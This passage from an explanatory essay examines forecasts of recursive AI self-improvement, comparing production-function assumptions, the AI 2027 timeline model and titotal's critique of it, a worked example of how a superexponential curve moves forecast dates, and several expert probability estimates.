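With the estimate in the second row, the reported 9 per cent would be enough. Replacing one published estimate with another therefore reverses the conclusion, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun. In a METR note (2026), two of the authors likewise call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

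The structure of this model matters as well as its numbers. Researchers usually estimate progress in algorithms by assuming that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers another formula, in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose *T* stays at 100 while *A* rises from 50 to 100 and then to 200. Capability goes from 5,000 to 10,000 to 20,000 under the first formula but stops at 10,000 under the second, because once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms don't help without larger training runs.

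The two formulas give identical results as long as *A* is no larger than *T*, so we couldn't tell which is right from a good fit with frontier models in a period when computing power was growing fast. Small models provide a test, because the first formula is wrong if new algorithms help them much less than they help large ones. One study found yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and Cunningham and colleagues accept this as conclusive evidence against the simple product. The finding doesn't establish the second formula, which they offer as an extreme case. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs, and they might look for different algorithms if they had a fixed stock of chips.

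Even a self-sustaining loop could leave most of the world's work unchanged. AI might become very good at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and that could be enough to sustain the loop. But AI might not improve as fast at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they acknowledge that a narrow system might discover a method that improves everything else.

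### Putting a date on it

In 2025, former OpenAI researchers and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges through recursive self-improvement around 2027. A computer model of when AI would reach the necessary abilities supported the scenario. The model used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, for an AI system to complete it about half the time.

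In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal objected at length to many of this model's details in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models* observes that much of the criticism concerned the choice to have the time horizon follow a superexponential curve in some of the model's runs, so that each doubling took less time than the last.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose AI systems can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length will double in the next six months. On one curve, every later doubling also takes six months, while on the other, each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

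| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 18 months | 16 months |
| 160 hours, about a working month | 44 months | 32 months |
| 20,000 hours, about ten working years | 86 months | 47 months |
| Infinite | Never | 60 months |

After three doublings the curves are less than two months apart, and measurements of time horizons are too uncertain to tell them apart reliably. By the time AI can do ten years' work, they are more than three years apart. A forecaster's date would depend mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on the data up to that point.

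The faster curve has the same shape as the one the basic growth model produces. In that model, however, the shortening follows when λ exceeds β and nothing else holds research back. A forecaster who starts from the curve assumes the acceleration, so the resulting early date is not evidence that acceleration will happen. Someone might have good reasons to expect such a curve, including feedback from AI research, but then the forecast is no better supported than those reasons.

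The critic, titotal, is a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI and describes the modellers as helpful and open to criticism. One of them, Eli Lifland, released an updated version of the model in June 2025, while titotal was finishing the critique. In titotal's view, the update met some of the objections, but most still stood. The modellers defended their model as the least bad one available and said that publishing it had let others see and criticise their reasoning.

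*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a forecasting model has to match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in several places. A strict standard seems right for this purpose. As the table shows, we can't tell from a good match with the past which curve will continue, but we have even less reason to trust a curve that doesn't match. *The practical value of flawed models* welcomes the critique but still defends using such models. Its author had run the code with the probability of superexponential growth set to almost zero. Publishing a model makes this kind of test possible, which is a better reason to publish it than any date it gives.

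Other forecasters have simply given their judgement. In August 2025, METR reported that the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance, and the median experienced forecaster an 8 per cent chance, that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. Effective computing power is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help.

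Clark's number is much higher, but he was predicting an AI system that could build its successor. Such a system would have automated the research. Whether the successor took less time to develop than the system itself would still depend on how hard the remaining ideas were to find and how long the experiments took.
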